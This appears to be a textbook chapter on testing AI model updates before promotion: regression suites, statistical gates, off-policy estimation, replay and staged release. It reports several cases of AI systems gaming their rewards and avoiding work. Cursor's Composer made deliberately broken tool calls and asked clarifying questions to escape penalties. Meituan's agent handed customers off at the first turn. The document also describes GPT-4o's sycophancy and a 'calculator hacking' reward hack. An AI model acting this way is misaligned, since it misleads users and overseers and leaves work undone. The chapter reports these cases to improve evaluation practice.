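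The last row of the table shows that changing the random seed can also cause regressions. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on the same data with a different seed. On the four tests they highlighted, between 2.3% and 4.2% of all cases flipped from right to wrong, while average accuracy hardly changed.

The retailer can measure the same effect without any training. In the earlier example, two runs of the incumbent on the same 1,000 tasks disagreed on 60 (6%). About half of those disagreements would be passes that turned into failures, so rerunning the incumbent would produce around 30 negative flips. The candidate's 40 are less worrying by comparison, but they may still include something serious.

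### A loss that the average hides

Suppose 50 of the gate tasks are refund requests. The team splits the results and finds this:

| Tasks | Number | Incumbent passes | Candidate passes | Only the candidate passes | Only the incumbent passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 50 | 48 | 40 | 1 | 9 |
| Everything else | 950 | 652 | 684 | 63 | 31 |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 724 | 64 | 40 |

The candidate gains 3.4 points on everything else but loses 16 points on refunds, where its failure rate rises from 4% to 20%. If refunds make up 5,000 of the retailer's 100,000 monthly conversations, refund failures would rise from about 200 a month to about 1,000.

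With only fifty tasks, the team should check whether chance could explain the loss. If the two policies were equally good at refunds, the probability that the updated one would win at most one of the ten tasks on which they disagreed would be 11/1,024, or about 0.011. That is fairly strong evidence of a regression if the team had named refunds as a critical slice before the test. If it instead picked the worst of 20 slices afterward, a Bonferroni correction raises the figure to 0.21, and a result this bad in at least one slice wouldn't be surprising.

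Promoting the candidate because the loss isn't significant after correction would still be a mistake. The estimated loss is 16 points on a task that involves customers' money, and another 100 refund tasks would probably settle the question. The team should run them before deciding whether to promote the candidate.

Regressions are harder to detect in smaller slices. If the gate set had contained ten refund tasks, the same deterioration would have produced one or two extra failures, too few to notice. A random sample of conversations contains few rare requests, which is a good reason to keep a separate suite with more of them.

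### What a narrow suite misses

A suite can't show a loss in something it doesn't test, which may be a type of request or a setting. For example, Verma used reinforcement learning on mathematics to retrain all the weights of Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, then tested it on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems. The model looked better or worse depending on how he ran it.

| Version | Most probable token, no thinking | Thinking mode |
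|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.0% | 45.8% |
| After training | 26.7% | 22.2% |

Verma first recorded the gain as a success and found the loss only when he ran both versions in thinking mode, where the model reasons at length before it answers. The update would have passed a regression suite that tested only short answers, even though it halved the model's score in the mode people would normally use for such problems.

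With 30 problems, the gain is from 3 correct answers to 8, which is weak evidence of any improvement. The loss in thinking mode is about 7 problems. Verma averaged four runs of the original model and three of the trained one, and scores varied by only 3 to 4 points between runs, so randomness in the answers is unlikely to explain the loss. But all the runs used the same problems and a single trained model, and this is one author's account of his own experiments.

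Verma also tested models trained with other methods. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, scored 46.7% in thinking mode. He suspects that full retraining damaged the layers that turn words into numbers and back, which his LoRA runs didn't change. The training runs also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish this.

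The gain without thinking may not have been a new ability either. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026), researchers exaggerated the effect of a reinforcement-learning update on the smaller Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode switched off. The model began to write the marker that normally ends its reasoning, at about the point where it would appear in thinking mode. Accuracy rose towards the original model's thinking-mode score but didn't exceed it. The test was exploratory, and the researchers chose the size of the exaggeration on the same 90 AIME problems they used to measure accuracy. Verma's figures fit the pattern, since the 26.7% without thinking is still well below the 45.8% that his original model reached with thinking.

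A test can also cover too narrow a subject. *Think Twice* (2026), a developer's report on the Metis-1.6 language models, gives scores for one model after two stages of fine-tuning.

| Test | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME mathematics | 59.6% | 60.0% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 32.8% | 71.1% |
| Calling tools (BFCL) | 12.4% | 58.6% |

The two models look almost identical on AIME alone. An update in the other direction, which destroyed the second model's ability to use tools, would look just as harmless. The developer then trained the models with reinforcement learning, found that this "traded breadth for shorter reasoning", and released the earlier versions instead.

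Preference training can cause losses that a safety suite won't detect if it only checks for harmful replies. In *FlipGuard*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe an aligned model that no longer directly answered "What are the toughest questions in the world?", which its predecessor had answered with a list of examples. To catch this, the suite also needs harmless requests that look slightly sensitive, with a helpful answer as the expected result.

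Zhu and colleagues measured flips in Mistral 7B after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. With one dataset, their reward model rated 55.9% of the new replies below the old ones. The figure was 39.9% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and 24.1% with Llama 3 70B. Only the judge differed, so a flip rate based on a judge's opinion means little unless the judge is named. The retailer's suite should use order records instead of a judge's opinion where it can.

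Records are also needed because an agent's words and actions can differ. The retailer might test, in a chat without tools, whether the agent asks for an order number before it promises a refund, and the candidate might pass every time. But it may still send the money before asking when it is connected to the payment system and dealing with an impatient customer late in a long conversation. A suite that contains only chat tests would miss this failure.

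### Building and maintaining a suite

Xie and colleagues suggest measuring regressions on either a development set or a collection of critical use cases. The retailer could build such a collection from four sources.

| Source | Example | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Past incidents | In March the agent refunded the same order twice | The payment record shows one refund |
| Essential functions | A customer asks where a parcel is | The agent gives the status in the order database |
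| Safety requirements | A caller asks for another customer's address | The agent doesn't disclose it, in any wording |
| Rare slices | A customer writes in Welsh about customs charges | The agent states the correct charge |

The regression suite isn't a random sample of conversations, so its pass rate doesn't estimate how well the agent serves customers. If a tenth of the suite concerns double refunds, that reflects one bad month, not how often customers make such requests. Estimating the agent's average performance still requires the gate set.

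A suite made up of tasks the incumbent has passed can also make an equally good candidate look worse. Suppose the team builds the suite from the 700 gate tasks that the incumbent passed. The incumbent scored 100% on these by definition, but it would probably score about 96% on a second run, because around 30 of the passes were lucky. A candidate that is exactly as good would therefore appear to have regressed. The team should run the incumbent again alongside each candidate, rather than compare the candidate with a stored perfect score.

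A new case should reproduce the fault it is meant to detect, so the faulty version should fail it and the repaired version should pass. After the double refund, someone saves the conversation, the state of the order database and the rule that the agent broke. It helps to write a few variants at the same time, with another product, a different tone or a refund split over two cards, because the developers may otherwise fix only the original conversation.

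Each case also needs a version number. If the retailer extends its return period from 30 days to 60, the expected answer to many requests changes. The team should edit those cases, record the reason and run both policies on the new versions. If the team compared the candidate's result on the new version of a case with the incumbent's result on the old one, it couldn't tell whether a difference came from the updated policy or the new return period.

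The team should remove a case from the suite when it duplicates another or when the requirement behind it no longer exists, such as when the retailer stops selling gift cards. The current candidate's failure on a case is not a reason to remove it. A case that every version has passed for two years is still worth keeping, because the fault it guards against could return in the next update. If running the whole suite takes too much time or money, the team can run such cases less often during development and all of them before a promotion.

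### Real regressions and unstable tests

When a case fails for the candidate after passing for the incumbent, the cause may lie outside both policies. The order database may have timed out, or a language model that marks the conversations may have been inconsistent. Timeouts usually appear in the tool logs, and sending the saved conversation to the marker again will reveal inconsistent marking. The team should repair these tests, since developers soon learn to ignore a suite that fails at random.

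If the test is sound, the apparent regression may still come from the policies' own randomness. To check, the team can run both policies another ten times each on the case. If the incumbent passes nine times and the candidate twice, the regression is almost certainly real, because a split that favoured the incumbent this strongly would arise by chance only about 0.3% of the time. If the incumbent passes six times and the candidate five, the original difference was probably luck. The team shouldn't count the original attempts, because it chose the case for having one pass and one failure.

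Reruns are for diagnosis and shouldn't change the gate score. Suppose a candidate has 64 wins and 40 losses, and the team reruns only the losses and discards the 25 it can't reproduce. The resulting record of 64 wins and 15 losses is too favorable, because many of the wins were also luck but the team didn't rerun them.

A test that fails intermittently can be revealing a real fault in the policy. If the candidate reveals a customer's address in one attempt out of ten, the failure counts despite the nine passes, because one caller in ten would get the address. Some teams rerun a failed test up to twice and accept it if any of the three attempts passes. Under that rule, a policy that fails a test on 20% of attempts would be accepted more than 99% of the time.

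### Must-pass cases and tolerated losses

Not every loss should block a promotion. If the candidate writes a slightly clumsier greeting but solves more problems, the retailer should probably accept the trade. But no number of better delivery answers makes up for disclosing an address. The team should decide which cases can block a promotion before it sees any results, because afterwards it will be tempted to treat the failed cases as unimportant.

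A must-pass case sets an absolute standard, so one confirmed failure blocks the candidate even if the incumbent fails the case too. If the incumbent does fail it, the team also has an urgent problem with the system already running.

The list of must-pass cases should stay short, because even a good candidate will sometimes fail one for a trivial reason. With 200 cases and a 0.1% chance of failing each, it will fail at least one in 18% of runs. If the team repeatedly overrules these failures, passing the cases is no longer a requirement for promotion.

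For losses that the team can tolerate, it can set a non-inferiority margin. This is the largest loss it would accept, chosen before the test. The candidate passes if a confidence interval for the difference rules out anything worse. With a margin of m and a one-sided 5% error rate, the condition is

d̄ − 1.645 × SE > −m,

where d̄ is the candidate's average score minus the incumbent's and SE is its standard error, both calculated from paired results.

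Suppose the retailer will accept a loss of up to 3 points on delivery questions in return for gains elsewhere. On 600 such questions, the candidate has 17 wins and 20 losses, so d̄ is −0.5 points and the standard error is 1.0. The lower limit is −2.2 points, so the candidate passes. With the same proportions of wins and losses on only 150 questions, the lower limit would be −3.8 points and the candidate would fail.

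A non-inferiority margin sensibly requires a team to show that any loss is acceptably small before promoting an update, which is harder to do with a smaller test. Under the common rule of promoting unless the team finds a significant loss, using a smaller test makes promotion easier because small tests rarely detect such losses.

The refund slice would fail any reasonable margin. Its average difference is −16 points with a standard error of 5.9, so the lower limit is about −26. Tolerated losses can add up over many promotions, so the team should apply the margin to comparisons with both the incumbent and a fixed older version.

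### What zero failures can show

Suppose the agent must check a customer's identity before it changes a delivery address. The team runs 300 trials and the candidate checks every time. If its true failure rate were p and the trials were independent, the probability of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

If a policy completes n trials without a failure, the upper 95% limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. For 300 trials, that limit is about 1%. If customers request 5,000 address changes a month, the policy could still make about 50 of them unchecked.

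To lower the limit to 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%. After a failure, the team can't discard that trial and restart the count unless it has changed the policy.

The limit assumes that the trials are independent. Running three conversations 100 times each produces 300 results, but they are good evidence only about those three conversations. The limit also applies only to the kinds of situation tested. If every simulated customer is polite and gives an order number, the result doesn't bound the failure rate with someone in a hurry who claims to be the account holder's husband.

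For severe harms, testing alone will rarely be enough. The retailer can't show by trials that the agent will make an unauthorised payment less than once in ten million conversations, because it would need about 30 million trials. It is much easier to give the payment system a rule that blocks unauthorised payments, whatever the agent does, and then test the rule.

### Can a team predict or reduce the flips?

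If a team could predict which requests the candidate will get wrong, it could send those to the incumbent and the rest to the candidate. In August 2026, Sheng and Lu looked for signals that would make this possible. They studied six updates to open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Their main analysis covered five of these updates, all to models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and used two multiple-choice tests, two mathematics tests and two programming tests.

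Some signals come from a single model, such as the new model's confidence in its answer. Others compare the two versions, such as how much higher a probability the new model assigns to a piece of text than the old one does. Sheng and Lu tested whether each signal improved on predictions based on the new model's confidence alone.

Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. Comparing the probabilities of the text helped most often in programming and harder mathematics, though in harder mathematics it helped in only three of the five updates. Combining several signals rarely beat the best single one. The old model's low confidence predicted flips fairly well on multiple-choice questions but poorly or not at all in programming, so the flips were not just the questions it had found difficult.

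The predictions became much worse without the correct answers, which are needed to tell which questions the old model got right. On MMLU-Pro, Sheng and Lu found that confidence had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85 on those questions alone, but only 0.59 to 0.63 on all questions (0.5 is chance). This is probably because confidence is also low on questions that both models get wrong. In use, nobody knows in advance which requests the old model would have handled correctly.

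Sheng and Lu then simulated sending the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model, in three combinations of update and test. Sending a request back can repair a flip, but it can also throw away a correct new answer. Judging risk by comparing the two versions gave a clear net gain in only one case, Gemma's update on the HumanEval programming tasks, where accuracy rose by 1.8 points, or 3 tasks out of 164. The researchers had also chosen that signal after seeing the results. For now, sending requests back to the old model seems a poor substitute for fixing the candidate.

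Training can reduce the number of flips. *MUSCLE* (2024) takes a small adapter that fine-tunes the new model for a task and trains it further on the same data. This training moves the adapter towards the old model's probabilities when it predicts the wrong next token and keeps it close to the new model when it predicts the right one.

In the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, the adapter cut flips on HellaSwag from 10.3% to 6.1% of all cases. Accuracy also rose, from 72.9% to 79.5%, and a model that makes fewer errors has fewer opportunities to flip. If flips had fallen only in proportion to errors, they would have dropped to about 7.8%, so the higher accuracy may account for more than half of the reduction. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that the adapter combines knowledge from both versions.

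The method helped much less when the new model was far better than the old one. Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of a set of school mathematics problems, so there was little reason to preserve its behaviour. In an update from Phi 1, the method reduced flips by 2% and lowered accuracy by 3 points.

Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, tried something simpler for classifiers retrained on more data. They fine-tuned the old model on the enlarged dataset, then mixed the old and new weights:

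θ = αθ_old + (1 − α)θ_new.

With α = 0 the mixture is the new model, and with α = 1 it is the old one. On three datasets, including requests to a virtual assistant and to a bank, mixing and its variants cut flips by up to a factor of three while keeping the improved accuracy. They argue that reducing flips matters because users notice at once when a familiar request stops working, but notice a better average only over time.

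Either method produces a new candidate, so the team has to run the tests again. The refund loss may also come from a prompt edit or a change to the tools, in which case there are no weights to mix.

### When the suite becomes another target

A fixed suite has the same weakness as a development set. Developers change the agent until it passes the cases they can see, perhaps just by adding the order number from the March conversation to the prompt.

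Test cases that developers can see are still useful after months of tuning. By then, a pass is only weak evidence that the agent can handle similar requests, but an agent that fails on a conversation its developers have specifically worked on is unlikely to do better with an unfamiliar one. Developers also need some visible cases to find out what went wrong.

The team can keep the visible cases and add hidden ones. For each past incident, the team puts the original conversation in the visible suite, and a separate keeper holds several variants. Developers know that the agent must never refund an order twice, but not which conversations the keeper will use to test this requirement. As with the visible and hidden coding tests, a much lower pass rate on the hidden variants suggests that the candidate has learned the visible cases rather than the requirement, unless the incumbent shows the same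 gap.

Hidden cases become less reliable as tests with repeated use, as gate tasks do, and the keeper can replace them in the same way. When developers need to see a hidden case to fix a serious failure, the keeper moves that case to the visible suite and writes a new variant. Yang recommends a rotating suite of this kind.

After each rotation, the team should run the incumbent on the new cases too, as it would with a refreshed gate set. To compare policies over several years, the team can leave part of the hidden suite unchanged and use that part only a few times a year.

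Rotating cases is easier than noticing that a whole category is missing. New variants of the double-refund case won't show that the candidate has become worse at reading customs forms. Somebody has to keep adding requirements, and new customer complaints are the most obvious place to find them.

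## Do held-out results predict behaviour in deployment?

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, then began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished because the model had become sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the pre-release checks.

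| Check | What it covered | What it indicated |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide | Nothing about sycophancy, which they didn't track |
| Expert testing | Conversations between experienced staff and the model | Some testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
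| A/B test | A small number of users, compared with users of the existing model | Users seemed to like the update |

The company had to weigh favourable numbers against a few testers' impressions. It released the update because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The offline tests missed the sycophancy because none of them measured it. The A/B test is more troubling because it involved real users. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's A/B tests also rely partly on those ratings, so a model that has learned to win approval will tend to win it in those tests too. Although the conversations in the test were new, the feedback wasn't independent of the feedback used in training.

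A short trial may also miss harm that builds up. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

The company finished the rollout on a Friday, and by Sunday something was clearly wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous model. It then began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to treating problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It planned other changes too, including an optional trial phase for users who want to give direct feedback.

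### Estimating a candidate from old logs

A team can sometimes use records of the incumbent's decisions to estimate how well a candidate would have done. Suppose a retailer's incumbent policy varies its response to complaints about damaged goods, and the retailer has logged 100 of these conversations.

| Offer | Incumbent's probability | Candidate's probability | Weight | Logged conversations | Successful |
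|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 | 20 | 18 |
| Replacement | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 80 | 48 |

The incumbent succeeded in 66% of these conversations. The candidate would offer refunds three times as often, so each refund conversation counts three times, and each replacement conversation counts half. The estimate for the candidate is

(3 × 18 + 0.5 × 48) / 100 = 78%.

This method is called importance sampling. For a conversation with T decisions, the estimate is

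R × Π π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ),

where R is the outcome on a scale from 0 to 1, and the product runs over all T decisions. The two probabilities are how likely the candidate and the incumbent were to choose the logged action aₜ in situation sₜ. The average over many conversations is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's performance, provided the incumbent sometimes takes every action the candidate might take. If it never offers a refund, the logs contain no evidence about refunds and the estimate will be too low.

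Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, turn this estimate into a rule for promotion:

1. Put a fifth of the logged data in a training set and the rest in a separate safety set.
2. Use the training set to find one candidate that is likely to do well and pass the safety test.
3. Use the safety set to calculate a lower bound on that candidate's performance, with confidence 1 − δ.
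4. Return the candidate if the bound is at least as high as a chosen baseline, such as the incumbent's performance. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

The safety set works as a gate set and tests only the policy that the search has chosen. The option to return nothing matters because the search always finds a highest-scoring policy, even when the data are too weak to show that any policy is safe.

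The most cautious of their three bounds caps each weighted outcome at a value c. With n conversations, the bound is

L = Ȳ − s√(2 ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where Ȳ and s are the average and standard deviation of the capped values. Capping reduces the influence of very large weights. It can only lower the average, since no outcome is negative, so L remains a valid lower bound.

In the retailer's example, no weighted outcome can exceed 3, so c can be 3. With δ = 5% and the 100 conversations in the table, L is 23%. With 1,000 conversations in the same proportions, L is 66.3%, so the candidate would barely pass against a baseline of 66%, despite an estimated lead of 12 points. A bound based on the t-test would be about 72.5% for the same 1,000 conversations, but the t-test assumes that the average is roughly normally distributed.

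Thomas and colleagues tested the method on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car must build up momentum to climb a hill. With the cautious bound, the method could find an improvement from 900 logged attempts, or from 400 with a precaution against overfitting. Wrongly approved policies made up less than 0.6% of results, below the allowed 5%.

The 5% limit applies to one round. The paper originally put the chance of any error over k rounds at no more than 2δ, but Thomas (2017) corrected this to kδ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. With δ = 5%, the corrected limit reaches 100% after 20 rounds and so guarantees nothing. The version that Thomas and colleagues recommend for repeated use also tests later candidates on old safety data that helped shape those candidates. This biases the test, but they expect the bound to be conservative enough to outweigh the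 bias.

### Why rare actions and long conversations cause trouble

Suppose the incumbent waives a delivery charge in one conversation out of 1,000, while the candidate would do so in half of them, so each logged waiver has a weight of 500. A sample of 1,000 conversations has a 37% chance of containing no waivers, in which case the estimate leaves out half of what the candidate would do. If the sample contains one waiver, it can add 50 percentage points to the estimate or nothing, depending on its outcome.

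Long conversations cause a similar problem because each conversation's weight is the product of its per-step ratios, the candidate's probability of the chosen action divided by the incumbent's. Suppose the incumbent chooses between two actions with equal probability at each step, and the candidate chooses them with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The ratio at each step is either 1.5 or 0.5. Over T steps, the average weight is always 1, but the average squared weight is 1.25ᵀ, which grows quickly. Dividing the number of conversations by the average squared weight gives a rough effective sample size.

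| Decisions per conversation | Average squared weight | Effective size of 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 8,000 |
| 10 | 9.3 | 1,070 |
| 20 | 87 | 115 |
| 50 | 70,000 | Less than 1 |

With 50 decisions, a typical conversation has a weight below 0.001, while a few unusual ones have very large weights. The estimate is still unbiased, but one of these unusual conversations can determine it.

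This makes the method hard to apply to language models, where every token is a decision and even a short reply may contain 100 tokens. The retailer could instead define broader actions, such as refunding, replacing or handing the customer to a person. It would then need to estimate how often each policy takes each action, and assume that all refund messages have the same effect. The method is better suited to simple repeated choices, such as which advertisement to show. Thomas and colleagues also tested it on a marketing problem of this kind, using a large company's data.

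Whatever the task, the logs are useful only if the future resembles the past. For example, the calculation for damaged goods would be wrong if the replacements came from a new supplier whose goods kept breaking.

### Replaying production conversations

A team can also have the candidate write new replies instead of reweighting old ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this at OpenAI on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message and had the candidate write the next reply. A language model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use.

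Replay can reveal actions that the incumbent policy has never taken, and it avoids the importance weights that can become extremely large in long conversations. But the team can't know how the user would have responded to the new reply, so it has to judge only the reply. The team must also decide what counts as bad behaviour in the realistic situations that replay provides. Replay might have revealed GPT-4o's sycophancy, but only if someone had looked for it.

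Williams and colleagues compared replay with a test made of prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour. They looked at 13 cases in which the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. Replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, and the other test did so in 7.

Replay did less well against a forecast that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, replay was closer to the real rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better, so one of the preregistered hypotheses failed. Replay was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A team can't know beforehand which rates will change, so the overall result is the fairer measure of accuracy. But the main reason to replay conversations is to get warning of new problems, which a forecast of no change can't provide.

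The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a kind of reward hacking that appeared with GPT-5.1. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay environment and production, such as tools that behaved differently. The older model's conversations weren't the main problem, because the rates still didn't match when Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own production conversations with GPT-5.4. Without the environment differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

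The retailer should therefore replay its incumbent too. If the incumbent skips the order number in 3% of real refund conversations but in none of the replayed ones, the retailer needs to fix the replay environment before relying much on the candidate's results.

Measuring rare behaviour also requires many replays. By the earlier rule for zero failures, a team needs about 100,000 replies without a case to rule out a rate above 0.003%, and even that result is unreliable if the grader misses cases. The ChatGPT figures exclude business customers, API use and conversations with attachments, so they don't describe behaviour in those settings.

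Outside researchers don't have production logs, but public conversations may be a rough substitute. OpenAI found that replays based on WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, predicted the real rates of undesirable behaviour to within a factor of about three on average. That is accurate enough to distinguish common problems from very rare ones, but not to detect a 20% increase.

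### Shadow runs, limited release and randomised comparison

In a shadow run, the candidate receives live requests at the same time as the incumbent, but customers see only the incumbent's replies. This shows how the candidate handles current requests, how quickly it responds and whether its software crashes. The team must let the candidate read the order database without letting it issue refunds. Because customers respond to the incumbent's replies, a shadow run, like replay, can't show how they would respond to the candidate's. For example, if the incumbent asks for a photograph when the candidate would have asked for an order number, the customer sends a photograph.

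Only a release to real customers shows how they respond. In a limited release, such as the canary stage that Breck and colleagues recommend, the candidate serves a small share of customers. A randomised comparison, or A/B test, assigns customers by chance to the current policy or the candidate, which makes the groups comparable apart from random differences. If customers volunteered to try the candidate instead, it might look better only because the volunteers were more patient.

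| Method | What it can observe | What it misses | Who is exposed to the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted logs | Real outcomes of actions the incumbent took | Actions the incumbent never took | Nobody |
| Replay | The candidate's next reply in past situations | Customers' responses and real tool effects | Nobody |
| Shadow run | Replies to current requests, speed and crashes | Customers' responses and completed actions | Nobody, if the team blocks its actions |
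| Limited release | Responses, completed actions and severe failures | Small differences and slow effects | A small share of customers |
| Randomised comparison | The average effect of using the candidate | Effects that appear only after the trial or at full scale | Everyone assigned to the candidate |

The first three methods still involve customers' data, so they carry privacy risks. They can also harm customers if the team runs them badly, for example by leaving a shadow agent able to send money.

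A limited release is better at detecting serious faults than at confirming small gains. If the retailer sends 1% of its 100,000 monthly conversations to the candidate, about 50 of the 1,000 will concern refunds. In the earlier example, the failure rate on refunds rose from 4% to 20%, so the team could expect about 10 failures instead of 2. Those 8 extra failures matter, but a full release would cause about 800 a month.

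Confirming a 2-point gain is much harder. Each customer talks to only one policy, so the team can't pair the results as it does on the gate set. It would need about 6,400 conversations for each policy, which would take more than six months at 1% of traffic. Increasing the share to 10% would cut this to about three weeks, but would expose ten times as many customers to the updated policy at once. It makes sense to look for severe failures at 1% before starting the larger comparison.

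The retailer should assign each customer, rather than each conversation, to one policy. Otherwise, a customer who receives a bad answer from the candidate may complain to the incumbent the next day, which would lower the incumbent's rating.

### Learning from live use

When developers train on live conversations, deployment both tests the model and supplies the next round of feedback. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at the Chinese company Meituan. The team trained a 31-billion-parameter model to replace GPT-5.4 in customer service for a food-delivery platform in seven regions.

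The new model serves some customers while GPT-5.4 serves the rest. Another AI model checks the new model's conversations for failures and works out whether the new model or something else, such as a tool, caused them. The developers train only on failures caused by the model. They then test every candidate on 559 frozen cases, in which a simulated customer talks to the agent and a simulated business system records whether the agent issued a refund or only said it had.

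The offline score is the average of the percentage of test cases that pass and the percentage of the resulting conversations in which inspectors confirm no fault. A candidate must score at least as high as the deployed version, then undergo an online comparison with GPT-5.4 and get a person's approval. Online satisfaction is the share of ratings with four or five stars.

| Version | Offline score | Satisfaction relative to GPT-5.4 in the same period |
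|---|---|---|
| V0 | 93.29 | −4.6 points |
| V1 | 94.39 | −8.0 points |
| V2 | 94.93 | −4.9 points |
| V3 | 95.42 | −3.1 points |
| V4 | 95.53 | +0.3 points |
| V5 | 96.07 | +1.7 points |

The offline score rose with every version, but the gap in satisfaction widened by 3.4 points from V0 to V1. This widening could easily be chance. The reported p-value of 0.03 for V0 implies a standard error of about 2.1 points. If V1's standard error was similar, the change in the gap has a standard error of about 3 points.

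For the same reason, the table is only modest evidence that the offline test works. The two measures correlate at about 0.7 over the six versions, but both mostly rose with time, and the surrounding software changed too. V5's lead over GPT-5.4 isn't statistically significant. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the two models are equal in satisfaction, and acknowledge that they haven't measured how closely their simulator resembles real conversations.

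They chose not to train on satisfaction ratings because few customers leave one, and a low rating may reflect a late courier or bad food. Keeping the ratings out of training also keeps them useful as a check, whereas in the GPT-4o trial, ratings had influenced both the model's training and its evaluation.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the model can be updated every five hours. Cursor collects users' responses to the current version, turns them into rewards and adjusts the weights. It then runs the new version on its test suites and releases it if there are no significant regressions.

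In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in users' code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues don't give sample sizes or confidence intervals. At one release every five hours, Cursor would make about 34 promotion decisions a week. If no update were any better and each were tested independently at the 5% level, one or two a week would pass by chance.

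Live feedback also created new ways to exploit the reward. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the drop in edits through monitoring and changed the reward.

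One of Meituan's experiments went wrong in a similar way. After Jiang and colleagues trained the model to prefer corrected replies over its original mistakes, it began handing customers to a person in the first turn. Inspectors found faults in 1.88% of its conversations, slightly fewer than for V5, but it passed only 15.1% of the test cases. A model that does less has fewer chances to make mistakes, so a team should monitor how much work an agent completes as well as how often it goes wrong.

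Both figures matter even when an update seems helpful. Cursor reported that a new version of Tab, an earlier model, made 21% fewer code suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Assuming the model had as many opportunities to make suggestions, users accepted about the same number in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The update mostly reduced unwanted suggestions rather than increasing the number of useful ones.

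### When promotion changes the environment

All the tests so far assume that the tasks would be much the same whichever policy was in use. Suppose the candidate passes 72.4% of conversations and the incumbent 70%. After the full release, people discover that the new agent often skips the order number, and fraudulent refund claims grow to 5% of conversations. If the agent handles only a fifth of these correctly, its overall pass rate becomes

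0.95 × 72.4 + 0.05 × 20 = 69.8%.

The measured gain of 2.4 points was correct for the customers who were there before, but the update made the service slightly worse.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Gets Worse*, call the relevant property improvement fidelity, which is how well the improvement seen in a test matches the improvement after deployment. Let π be the incumbent, π′ the candidate, and M[π] the environment that results from using π. The test estimates

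Δ_test = J_test(π′) − J_test(π),

where J_test is a policy's test score. The actual improvement is

Δ_real = J(π′; M[π′]) − J(π; M[π]),

where J is a policy's performance in the given environment. Each policy counts in the environment that it brings about. A promotion goes wrong if Δ_test is positive and Δ_real is negative.

If the test score is within ε of every policy's real performance, the measured improvement is off by at most 2ε, so it has the right sign whenever the real improvement is larger than 2ε. A test that is accurate only on average doesn't guarantee this. For example, a test might correctly score 101 policies whose real performance runs from 0 to 1 in equal steps, except that it swaps the scores of two neighbours. Its average error is only 0.0002, but if developers propose replacing the better of those two policies with the worse, the test will always show an improvement when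 real performance falls.

Wang and colleagues then looked for reversals in 90 simulated promotion decisions, set in two simplified poker games and a group of multi-agent games. Each decision included several candidates and the option to keep the incumbent. In 51 of the decisions, none of the options that looked best in the test was among the best after the other players had responded. In Leduc, one of the poker games, 2.5% of the apparent improvements were harmful when opponents had one step to adapt, compared with 51.7% when they had eight.

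Poker opponents profit directly from exploiting a change, while most people asking about a parcel have no reason to adapt, so the 51 cases out of 90 are not an estimate of how often ordinary updates backfire. The result is more relevant to fraud detection, pricing and content moderation, where people gain by finding a policy's weaknesses.

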